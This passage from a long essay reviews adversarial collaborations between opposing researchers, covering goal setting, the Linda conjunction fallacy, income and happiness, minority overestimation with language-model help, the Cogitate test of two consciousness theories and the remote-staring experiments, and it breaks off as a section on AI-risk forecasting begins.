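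None of this helps if one side refuses to start. Kahneman once proposed a collaboration to two former friends who had written an aggressive comment on his work, and one of them replied that a controversy would be more interesting. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of joint studies, says they seem to work best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. In fields where scholars have spent years trying to destroy each other, he says, the idea that they would want to work together is a fantasy. Jussim thinks Ferguson is mostly right, but sees this as a practical difficulty rather than an objection to the method.

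### Goals that come with a reason

In the dispute over goal setting, Latham had found that assigned goals worked about as well as goals people helped set, while Erez had found that assigned goals worked much worse. Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) reported their four joint experiments in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*.

The main cause was the difference in instructions. Erez's experimenters had told people what goal to achieve and little more, while Latham's had also given a reason for it, a style known as "tell and sell". People who were assigned a goal tersely did worse than those who had helped to set theirs, but this disadvantage largely disappeared when experimenters explained the goal.

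Each side had reported its own results correctly, but they had compared participation with two different treatments and called both "assigned goals". This explained why the two laboratories had disagreed, and it was unusually convenient because neither had to disown any data. Participation could still be useful, since people who discuss a goal may also work out a better way to reach it, and an experiment on motivation could easily miss that. The remaining question was how much participation adds once a manager has explained the goal properly.

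Two laboratories could disagree over an AI benchmark because only one of them told the model what the task was for, even though both reported that they "gave the model the task."

### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 study started from a famous puzzle in which participants read about Linda, who is bright and outspoken and cared about social justice as a student. Many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had treated this error, called the conjunction fallacy, as evidence that people judge probability by resemblance.

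Hertwig objected that the effect disappears if you ask about frequencies, for example how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He also thought that some participants misread "and" as including everyone in either group, as it does in an invitation to "friends and colleagues". If 5 of the 100 women are bank tellers and 60 are feminists, someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" that way could correctly answer with a number as high as 65.

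To remove the ambiguity, Mellers and colleagues tried two phrases that Hertwig proposed, "and are" and "who are". Hertwig predicted that the effect would vanish with both. Kahneman agreed about "who are" but expected the effect to remain with "and are", so only "and are" could test their disagreement.

Mellers ran three experiments as arbiter. Asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the effect, whichever phrase she used. This contradicted Hertwig, and it meant both men had been wrong about "who are". But when the experimenters removed the filler items, which were unrelated descriptions that participants also judged, the effect disappeared with Hertwig's phrases. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted this differently, and their article gave both interpretations.

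So they established that a frequency question is not enough to eliminate the effect, but not why the fillers mattered or what the effect implies about human reasoning. Kahneman says all three of his collaborations that involved experiments ended with messy results and wrong predictions on both sides. He was disappointed at first but later came to think this was desirable, because it may be best for both opponents to be wrong if neither is going to concede.

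Researchers outside the dispute later tested whether people misread "and". In *The Conjunction Fallacy: A Misunderstanding about Conjunction?*, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) checked how participants understood the word. Most understood it in the logical sense, and many of those still made the error. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated part of the 2001 study with 1,032 people. Different groups judged the unlikely description, the likely one, or the two joined by "and" or by "and are". For Linda, they found the conjunction effect and no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation. For James, the other character in the study, they found no effect, which is evidence against the view that it is universal. An opponent of Kahneman could still cite the James result, but the explanation that people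 misread "and" looks weak.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising above that level. He used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed adults how they felt at that moment, and collected about 1.7 million answers. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so an increase from $50,000 to $100,000 was associated with the same gain as an increase from $100,000 to $200,000.

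In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked for an explanation that would fit both studies. They reanalyzed Killingsworth's data rather than running a new experiment. At each level of income, they separately examined the least happy people, those in the middle and the happiest.

The leveling-off appeared only among the least happy, roughly the bottom fifth, whose happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then stopped rising. Among people in the middle, happiness rose steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. The two bends canceled out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

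The survey questions explained the rest. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Someone who goes from fairly happy to very happy answers "yes" both times, so the survey could not detect the change. It measured unhappiness reasonably well but was mislabeled as a measure of happiness.

Of the three studies, this one came closest to full agreement. Kahneman gave up his claim that the plateau was general but still held that it applied to an unhappy minority. Killingsworth kept his average but accepted that it hid this minority. The two had an advantage over Kahneman and Hertwig because they were arguing about the shape of a curve in existing data and did not need to agree on how the mind works.

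The study's main weakness is that the researchers tested the new explanation on data that one of them had already analyzed. A fresh sample would have been a harder test. This kind of survey also can't show whether money makes people happier or happier people earn more. The difference in happiness was small, too. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000.

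### Language models as drafters

Working out who claims what and finding an experiment that can distinguish between the claims take a lot of reading. One team used large language models for part of this work in a dispute that had run in a scientific journal since 2022.

The dispute began with *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022). In 12 experiments with 942 participants, the researchers found evidence that members of minority groups stand out and that people overestimate how many there are. Few would dispute that, since people also overestimate the number of rare marbles in a jar. The disagreement was over the fifth experiment, in which White American participants saw sets of faces that were either 25% Black or 25% White and overestimated the Black minority more. Kardosh and colleagues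 took this to show that knowing that a group is a minority in society adds to the error.

In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues pointed out that the darker faces stood out more against the white background. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using white and black backgrounds, and found that changing the background could reverse the difference. They then tested 195 people with light and dark gray discs, about which nobody has social knowledge, in place of faces and got a similar pattern. Kardosh's side answered with a preregistered replication in which participants again overestimated the Black minority more, but this did not end the dispute.

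In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) brought both camps together. Language models extracted and organized the competing propositions, which the researchers used to identify the central disagreements. The models also generated initial experimental designs, which the human collaborators refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities.

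Varying both avoids the problem of brightness. Suppose, for example, that everyone overestimates a 25% minority by 5 points, darker faces add 4 points because they stand out, and social knowledge adds 3 points when the minority in the display is also a minority where the participant lives.

| Minority where the participant lives | Estimate when Black faces are 25% | Estimate when White faces are 25% | Gap | Gap if only brightness matters |
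|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 37 | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| White residents | 34 | 33 | 1 | 4 |

Researchers who study only the first kind of community find a gap but can't tell whether brightness or social knowledge produced it. Brightness should affect both communities alike, so a gap that differs between them suggests a social cause.

In the experiments, people overestimated the percentage of minority faces, and did so even more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community. That supports Kardosh's side on the main question, though Gayet's camp had been right that the original experiment could not establish it. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged, and all four of the 2022 critics co-wrote the joint article.

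The experiment does not show whether the models saved time or improved the design, because Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their procedure with a collaboration that had no AI. The dispute was also easy to extract, because the critics had put their whole case in a two-page letter, and crossing two factors is standard in psychology. The models' more unusual contribution may be social. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. People may find it easier to accept a summary that their opponent did not write. But a process that seems fair may not be, and both camps still had to check that the models had stated their positions correctly.

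The joint experiments also tested only the explanations that the collaborators brought with them, so agreement between the two camps can leave disputes with other researchers unresolved. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (February 2026), Kardosh and Sklar argued with Guay and colleagues, who were not part of the collaboration. Guay and colleagues attribute overestimates in surveys to uncertainty, which makes people shift their answers towards the group sizes they would expect. Kardosh and Sklar replied that their participants had judged a 45% minority to be more than half of the display, and that a shift towards any expected minority size below 50% cannot produce such an answer. They accept that both groups' proposed mechanisms probably operate.

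### Starting with a position paper

Computational neuroscientists have a version that puts off the experiment. Since about 2020, the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference has organized what it calls generative adversarial collaborations, in which opposing camps first debate in public and then write a joint position paper. The paper explains the controversy and proposes a way to resolve it. (The name has nothing to do with generative AI.)

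A team submits a proposal, which the organizers publish so that other researchers can comment or join. The team then holds a workshop of three or four hours at the conference, where participants debate and then look for experiments for which the theories predict different results. The organizers ask for a position paper about six months later and invite outsiders to publish commentaries on it. One debate is over whether the brain computes with probabilities, a question no single laboratory is likely to settle.

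Designing a study together lets opponents find a bad definition or a missing control before anyone spends money on data. Blohm and colleagues say that early criticism of this kind was extremely useful, although few people used the open reviews. Participants also have to state their auxiliary assumptions and which observations their theory is supposed to explain. Some teams discovered a third theory that both camps opposed.

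It is hard to keep a project moving after the workshop. Senior scientists may have had most of what they wanted, discussion and contacts, by the time it ends, and they don't need another publication. Blohm and colleagues recommend finding at least a little funding and putting an early-career researcher in charge, since that person does need a publication and may be less committed to a camp. Many teams asked the organizers what to do after the position paper, but the organizers had deliberately left that open. The organizers count it as progress even if a team only clarifies its terms.

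Kahneman's favorite collaboration also produced a paper but no experiment. He and Gary Klein, who is best known for admiring expert intuition, worked for six or seven years on when to trust it. They agreed on three conditions for trusting it and became close friends, though Kahneman remained critical of expert intuition and Klein still admired it.

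## The joint test of two theories of consciousness

Most joint studies involve a few researchers and inexpensive experiments. The Cogitate consortium used adversarial collaboration on a much larger scale to test two leading theories of consciousness against each other. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports the results of the consortium's first experiment, which had 256 participants.

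### Two theories and three predictions

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose best-known advocate is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important in that network. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition, which is needed only when there is something new to broadcast. When someone looks at an unchanging picture, ignition should occur when the picture appears and again when it vanishes, with little prefrontal activity in between.

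According to integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, an experience is a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. A quantity called phi measures how much more that structure is than the sum of its parts. IIT's proponents think phi is highest in the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain, where neurons form dense local grids. Under IIT, the structure must last as long as the experience, because the two are the same thing.

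Phi and the workspace's computations are hard to test directly, so the two sides looked for disagreements about where and when the brain should be active.

| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read out what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must carry this information, along with other areas | Best in the posterior cortex, and adding prefrontal activity should not help |
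| How long does the activity last? | A prefrontal burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears and another after it vanishes | Posterior activity lasts as long as the picture |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas specialized for faces or objects synchronize briefly with the prefrontal cortex | The same areas synchronize with the early visual areas V1 and V2 throughout |

### Who designed the study and who ran it

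*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) reports that a group met at the Allen Institute in Seattle in early 2018 to list contrasting predictions of the two theories. The project's leaders, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, then spent several months designing the experiments with the leading theorists. The theorists endorsed the predictions, and the group preregistered them along with what would count as a pass or a failure.

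The third prediction was critical for both theories, but the first was not critical for IIT. IIT concerns information as it exists for the brain itself, which may differ from what an outside observer can extract.

Researchers without a commitment to either theory were supposed to collect and analyze the data, but the separation was incomplete. According to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's web page about the article, the IIT proponent Melanie Boly was also a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients, and gave advice on methods. An opponent could object to this because IIT passed one of its critical tests, on how long activity lasts, with data from those patients. But IIT failed another critical test, on synchrony, partly with data from the same group, which makes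 serious bias less likely.

### The experiment

Participants watched a series of pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols. Each stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and was easy to see. Some faced forward and others were turned left or right.

In each block of trials, participants looked for two particular pictures, for example one face and one object. All other faces and objects were relevant to the task, while letters and symbols were irrelevant. Other blocks reversed this. The prefrontal cortex is also involved in decisions and responses, so activity there that appeared only for relevant pictures might have come from those processes rather than from seeing the pictures. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had consciously seen the irrelevant pictures too.

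The consortium recorded brain activity in three ways because each has a different weakness. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 people, tracks blood oxygen. It locates activity well but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102 people, measures magnetic fields outside the head. It is fast but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes are precise in both time and location but cover only the areas where surgeons put them.

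For fMRI and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to tune their analyses, then ran them unchanged on the remaining two-thirds. The electrode data were too scarce to split, which matters because several of the most important results depend on them. After exclusions, the main results come from 73 people with fMRI, 65 with MEG and at most 32 with electrodes.

### Where conscious content can be decoded

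Decoding means training a program to tell from brain activity what a person is looking at. Ferrante and colleagues trained programs to distinguish faces from objects on trials where the pictures were irrelevant to the person's task, then tested the programs on trials where the pictures were relevant. They also did the reverse. A program that succeeds both ways is probably detecting the picture and not the task.

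With the electrodes, programs using posterior activity were right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For programs using prefrontal activity, accuracy reached about 70% for a few tenths of a second. With fMRI, the figures were about 75% for posterior activity and 60% for prefrontal. So the prefrontal cortex carries some information about what kind of thing a person sees even when the person has no use for it. This was a success for GNWT, since skeptics could have expected the information to disappear once the task no longer required it.

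The theory did worse on orientation. Participants could see which way a face was turned, so under the theory, the prefrontal cortex should have carried that information. When the researchers averaged groups of trials, programs using posterior electrodes could tell left, right and front views apart about 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Programs using prefrontal activity failed with both electrodes and fMRI. They reached 35% with MEG, but that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

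Ferrante and colleagues measured the strength of such failures with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without the predicted effect. The prefrontal electrode data were between 5 and 9 times more likely if there was no information about face orientation to decode than if there was. Someone who started at even odds would become 84% to 90% sure that there was none. The study did not record from single neurons, which might still carry information that these electrodes blur together.

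Ferrante and colleagues give two criteria for passing this test, and whether GNWT failed depends on which one is used. They first say that a theory passes only if both category and orientation can be decoded. In their discussion, they describe a more lenient rule, under which evidence for either one was enough to avoid failure. GNWT fails under the first rule unless the doubtful MEG result counts, and does not fail under the second.

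IIT passed this part of the test, but it would probably have passed even if it were false. Adding prefrontal activity to posterior activity never improved the decoding, and for faces and objects the electrode data favored this result by a Bayes factor of more than 19,000. But the result is also compatible with GNWT, because a broadcast repeats information without adding any. Many other theories also predict that the areas that process vision carry the most information about pictures.

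### Whether activity lasts as long as the picture

Only 25 of the 657 posterior electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. IIT still passed, because the agreed rule required sustained, content-specific activity in the posterior cortex but didn't require most electrodes to show it. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 behaved as IIT predicted, and most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared.

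The overall pattern of posterior activity also distinguished faces from objects while the picture remained on the screen. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although people still saw the face. The consortium described this as a challenge to IIT even though the theory had met the agreed criteria.

In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. This is the study's strongest evidence against either theory. The analysis could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. Weak signals cannot easily explain their absence from the prefrontal cortex either, because it responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

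This failure is informative because the check in visual areas succeeded. Ferrante and colleagues write that the study set a high bar for both theories, which made failures more informative, but a high bar alone would make them less informative, as with the harsh test of the ZAP70 claim.

An exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with paired bursts, but they came after 0.15 seconds, earlier than GNWT predicts. The MEG data did not clearly support either theory. Two independent studies using similar methods with implanted electrodes agreed with the prefrontal result, which partly makes up for the lack of a held-out sample.

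The prediction had a loophole. In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues wrote that GNWT predicts ignition when a picture appears and "possibly also" when it vanishes, and that the second ignition should occur if people consciously detect the disappearance. The surprise memory test showed that people had seen the pictures, but not that they had noticed them vanish. Ferrante and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the change to a blank screen clearly altered what people experienced, so the workspace should have registered it. But someone waiting for the next target may pay little attention to the end of the last picture. The two sides could have agreed beforehand on a way to check whether people noticed the disappearance.

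### Which areas synchronize

Two areas are synchronized when their electrical rhythms keep a steady relationship. The preregistered measure, pairwise phase consistency (PPC), starts with how far one area's rhythm leads or lags the other's on each trial, expressed as an angle θ. The researchers then compare the angles for every pair of trials, j and k:

PPC = average of cos(θ_j − θ_k) over all pairs of trials

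If the lag is the same on every trial, the result is 1. If it varies at random, the result is close to 0.

Both theories failed on this measure. IIT predicted lasting synchrony in the gamma band, a range of fast rhythms closely linked to neural firing. The electrodes instead showed brief synchrony at slower frequencies between V1 or V2 and the areas specialized for faces or objects. The ordinary response to a new picture explained most of this synchrony. GNWT predicted brief synchrony between the specialized areas and the prefrontal cortex, but the electrodes showed none in the predicted period.

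These failures are weaker evidence than the missing prefrontal bursts. The Bayes factors from the electrodes ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 against IIT's prediction and from 2.6 to 5.3 against GNWT's. A factor of 1.15 is almost no evidence, since it would move someone from even odds to only 53%. Coverage was also poor in the areas most important for testing IIT's prediction. The protocol called for about 50 patients with electrodes, but the consortium recruited 34, and only 12 of their electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

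After the preregistered measure supported neither theory, the consortium tried another, which compares changes in signal strength instead of timing. This measure showed links between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and the object areas in the period GNWT had predicted, while the links with V1 and V2 were again brief. The fMRI data linked the face area with both V1/V2 and part of the prefrontal cortex, as both theories would predict, but showed no such links for the object area. These results are somewhat encouraging for GNWT's proponents, but they need a preregistered test on new data.

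### The bet and the open letter

The consortium presented its findings in New York in June 2023, at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. There the neuroscientist Christof Koch, an IIT proponent in the study, conceded a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had helped plan the study. In 1998 Koch had bet a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that the Cogitate results supported his concession.

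The bet produced a winner because it had a deadline and put the burden of proof on Koch. If the evidence was still unclear in 2023, Chalmers would win. The study had no such rule, so unclear evidence ruled out neither theory.

PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls 2023 a particularly low point in a debate that was already acrimonious at times. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading theory that had now been tested. In their view, the study had tested only some theorists' predictions, which had little logical connection to IIT's core ideas. They also objected to what the theory implies, for example that clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish may be conscious.

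Chalmers replied that IIT has many problems but that the label was disproportionate and would damage the whole field. IIT's proponents later answered that the dispute was between an approach that starts from the properties of experience and one that starts from the functions the brain performs.

The signers had a point that the study didn't directly test the core of IIT. Melloni and colleagues themselves call the location of consciousness in the posterior cortex an "auxiliary prediction" of the theory. But the study didn't directly test GNWT's computational core either, and the letter did not call GNWT pseudoscience. IIT's proponents had also said that a lack of lasting synchrony would count against them, and when the synchrony failed to appear, they acknowledged that the prediction had not been confirmed. People defending a pseudoscience don't usually do that, though it doesn't show that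 phi can be tested.

### How the two sides read the results

The 2025 article included separate responses from the proponents. Boly, Koch and Tononi said that the results supported IIT's claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. This goes well beyond the data, because the prefrontal cortex was active when pictures appeared and the researchers did not inactivate it to see whether people still saw them. Doing so would test the claim much more directly. IIT predicts that people would still see faces, though without any aspects of the experience that the prefrontal cortex contributes.

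The IIT proponents gave several reasons for the missing synchrony. Their point that there were only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2 is persuasive, and the consortium accepts that limited sampling could explain the result. They also complained that the final analysis used looser criteria for choosing electrodes than the preregistered ones, and so included sites that IIT would not expect to be involved. Ferrante and colleagues say that restricting the analysis to active electrodes gave similar results. Finally, the IIT proponents suggested that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. That may be true, but it is a new prediction and can't be tested with the brief low-frequency synchrony that prompted it.

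On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* argues that the study confirmed several important GNWT predictions, including a burst of activity after a picture appears, whether or not the picture matters to the task, and synchrony between sensory areas and the prefrontal cortex. The reply gives the predicted period for the burst as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but the preregistered period was 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Its list of confirmed predictions does not include a burst when the picture vanishes. Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction of the theory in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France.

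The reply also objects that the study used only clearly visible pictures, so it could not test GNWT's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is partly right, because showing that ignition is enough to make something conscious would require checking that it doesn't happen for pictures people fail to see. But GNWT also holds that ignition is necessary whenever the content of consciousness changes, and visible pictures can test that. If people clearly experience a change without ignition, that part of the theory is wrong. Dehaene had endorsed the predictions about visible pictures before the data came in.

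### Particular predictions and whole theories

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. But *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary published in November 2023, concluded: "If IIT did not win, its contender certainly did worse." That is a defensible reading of the score, since IIT met its criteria on how long activity lasts and GNWT did not. The score is still a poor guide to which theory is true, because IIT's successes were mostly on predictions that many of its rivals share.

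The study should still change a neutral reader's beliefs about some specific predictions. Prefrontal activity carries information about a picture's category even when the task doesn't require that information, which counts against the view that such activity reflects only the task. The prefrontal cortex probably does not ignite every time a visible picture vanishes, at least not at the time GNWT's proponents had specified. Whether there is lasting gamma synchrony with V1 and V2 remains open because the study had so few electrodes there.

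The experiment did not settle which theory is right, and its design made that outcome likely. It tested each theory's account of where and when the brain is active, so, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a losing side could change that account and keep the rest of its theory. The consortium had given the predictions different weights, but it had no formula for combining results across predictions and recording methods, so the two sides could emphasize different results. GNWT and IIT could also both be wrong. A 2024 survey mentioned in PsyPost's article counted more than 200 theories of consciousness.

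*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, argues that the more important lesson is about measurement. For example, higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state, and some of them make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex. A result there can therefore count for or against several theories at once, and better statistics would not distinguish between them. Proponents would need to find a measurement for which the theories predict different results.

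### Later joint tests

The consortium planned a second Cogitate experiment to address the complaint about visible pictures. Participants play an absorbing video game while pictures of faces and objects appear in the background. The game stops occasionally, and participants report whether they just saw something at a particular spot. Because they are busy playing, they miss some pictures that are physically as strong as the ones they notice. Later they watch a replay and look for the pictures, which should then be easy to see.

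GNWT predicts that when people notice a picture, prefrontal activity is stronger after about 0.25 seconds and information about the picture can be decoded there. Neither should occur when they miss the picture. The theories also make different predictions about brain activity just before a picture appears. According to GNWT, high prefrontal activity then makes people more likely to miss the picture, because the workspace is occupied with something else. IIT predicts that people are more likely to see a picture when the relevant posterior areas are already more excitable or better synchronized. The consortium has preregistered the fMRI and MEG parts of this experiment. ARC-COGITATE's *Publications* page lists papers from 2026 describing the data from the first experiment, but no results from the second.

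*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Koch and Tononi are among the coauthors. Researchers can choose where to place electrodes in an animal, so they could cover V1 and V2 properly and record from single neurons. But animals cannot describe what they see, which gives the losing side a new auxiliary assumption to dispute.

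A consortium called Intrepid is testing IIT against theories that treat perception as the brain's prediction of what is causing its sensory signals. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, which concerns the blind spot, the small region of each eye's view where the retina has no light receptors. IIT predicts that differences in how neurons are connected will distort the experience of space there, even without neural activity. This is a better test of IIT than decoding pictures from visual areas, because the prediction comes from the theory's unusual claim that connections matter even when the neurons are inactive.

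Intrepid also plans to use a Bayesian method to combine the results of its experiments and compare the theories on predictions their leaders have registered. Ferrante and colleagues had called for a formal framework of this kind. The method should make it harder for each side to count only the results it likes. But the leaders still decide how strongly their theories imply each prediction, and a theory whose leader registers only cautious predictions will lose little support if they fail.

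## Whether joint studies settle disputes

Researchers who finish a joint study are usually glad they did it, but hardly any say they lost. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Twenty-seven of them would take part in another, though nine of those only in the right circumstances. Most rated the joint study above their other work, and nobody rated it lower.

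When Isch and colleagues asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a complicated answer. The 34% overstates how common concessions were, because people who reported a change said either that both sides had moved by similar amounts or that the opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said the results favored the opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

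Luck is unlikely to explain why no respondent said that the opponent came out ahead. Three of the 29 respondents were arbiters, and if each of the other 26 had a one-in-ten chance of saying this, there was only a 6% chance that nobody would. The results may have been mixed, or the people who did badly may not have replied. Some may also have read mixed results in their own favor. Isch and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they asked people to look back and had no record of their earlier beliefs.

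Their sample also leaves out the collaborations most likely to have gone badly. They knew of one whose members gave up on a joint article and published separately, but nobody who had left a collaboration unfinished replied. Researchers who suspect that their theory is weak may never agree to start. If so, clear defeats are rare partly because the researchers most likely to lose don't take part. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting those researchers' less prominent collaborators, who know the theory and presumably have less to lose.

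### When a nuanced answer is a result

Isch and colleagues argue that many theories in social science hold only under some conditions, so a joint study makes progress if it shows where each side is right. They think it is a mistake to expect one side to win. An arbiter of several collaborations told them that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the results so far "have not warranted that".

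This defense is fair for some studies. In the dispute over goal setting, the researchers found that assigned goals work badly when nobody gives a reason for them. Neither laboratory had known this, and any manager could check it on new staff. A conclusion that both sides were partly right in different contexts is weaker, because chance can produce it. Suppose an effect does not exist and researchers test for it in 20 independent contexts at the usual 5% significance threshold. They have a 15% chance of finding at least one significant result in favor of each side.

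The two sides could guard against this by naming the contexts in which each should be right and repeating the study there. But once they have published a joint article in which neither side lost, they have little reason to pay for another study.

### A skeptic and a proponent stare at the same people

Nuance is harder to settle for when the dispute is over whether something exists at all. In surveys, 68% to 94% of people say they have felt someone staring at them and turned round to find it was true. The psychologist Richard Wiseman, a skeptic about psychic abilities, had found no sign in his own experiments that people can detect a stare they can't see, but Marilyn Schlitz, a proponent, had found such signs in hers. They decided to run the same experiment side by side to see whether they would still get different results.

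Wiseman and Schlitz reported their first attempt in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* in 1997. Each participant sat in a room at Wiseman's university with electrodes on two fingers to measure the skin's electrical resistance, which changes when a person is aroused. About 20 meters away, the experimenter stared at the participant on a television screen for 16 periods of 30 seconds and directed attention elsewhere for another 16, in random order. Wiseman tested 16 people and Schlitz tested another 16.

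Schlitz's participants were more aroused when she stared at them. If staring had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Wiseman's participants showed no reliable difference (p = 0.64).

When the two experimenters compared their groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17), so the study does not establish that the experimenter mattered. One result can fall just inside the 5% threshold and another well outside it without the two differing by much. Most participants had also gone to whichever experimenter was free, rather than to one chosen at random.

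A second study, at the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California, where Schlitz worked, seemed to repeat the pattern. A conference version of the report on their third study, in the Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005), gives figures for all three studies.

| Year of report | People each experimenter stared at | Schlitz staring | Wiseman staring |
|---|---|---|---|
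| 1997 | 16 | Effect size 0.50, p = 0.04 | Effect size 0.11, p = 0.64 |
| 1999 | 35 | Effect size 0.33, p = 0.05 | Effect size 0.07, p = 0.69 |
| 2006 | 50 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

According to the parapsychologist Chris Roe (2016), in *Experimenter as Participant*, participants in Schlitz's second study were less aroused when she stared. Her statistical test counted a difference in either direction, so both studies came out significant. But if the claim is that staring arouses people, the second result counts against it. Weighted by the number of participants, her two effects average −0.07, which is close to zero.

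The two experimenters had also behaved differently. Between the second and third studies, the psychologist Caroline Watt interviewed them about how they ran their sessions. The interviews appear in German translation in *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005). Schlitz says that she usually prayed beforehand, put people at ease and told them that earlier research suggested the effect was real. While staring, she moved about and said their names. Wiseman explained the experiment in a businesslike way and found the staring extremely boring.

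Schlitz thought nobody could form the necessary intention without some belief in the effect. If she was right, a skeptic could never produce it, and Wiseman's results would not count against it. The 1997 article mentions that both experimenters may have used psychic powers to get the results they wanted, in which case Wiseman's failure to find the effect would itself be the result of psychic influence. A skeptical article from the Center for Inquiry (2000) objects that such an influence would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect. Roe, who takes experimenter effects seriously, says that if these powers have no limits, the hypothesis is unfalsifiable.

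The third study, *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006), could have narrowed this down because it separated greeting from staring. An assistant randomly assigned 100 people to the four combinations of greeter and starer, and each participant sat in a steel-walled chamber. If Schlitz's warmth had produced the earlier results, the people she greeted should have responded, and if her staring had, the people she stared at should have responded.

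Neither happened. The average score was 0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.2, on a scale where zero means no difference between staring and looking away. Who greeted the participants and who stared at them made no detectable difference.

Schlitz and colleagues gave two possible explanations. The earlier results might have been flukes or products of an undetected flaw, in which case the third study correctly found nothing. Or the effect might be real but something had disrupted it in the third study, such as the experimenters' lack of motivation now that the work was no longer new. They predicted that skeptics would prefer the first explanation and proponents the second, and said the evidence did not firmly rule out either.

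The proponents' case has some merit. If the effect occurs only when Schlitz both greets participants and stares at them, only 25 people were in the relevant group, so the study had about a 38% chance of detecting an effect as large as the second study's. She and Wiseman had planned for 35 people in each group but ran short of time and money. Roe reports that both had felt less motivated, though they could not show that this caused the failure to find an effect. He accepts that better methods could explain it equally well.

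The series should still lower a neutral reader's belief in the effect. Schlitz's results were positive, then reversed, then absent in the largest and most careful study. Neither side had to concede, because they had not agreed beforehand whether a null result would count against the effect, or whether an experimenter's boredom would invalidate such a result.

### Looking for a test of AI risk

A staring experiment takes less than an hour for each participant, but some disputes about AI concern what will happen by the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, tried adversarial collaboration on one of these disputes in April and May 2023. An earlier tournament had shown that AI experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the danger from AI.

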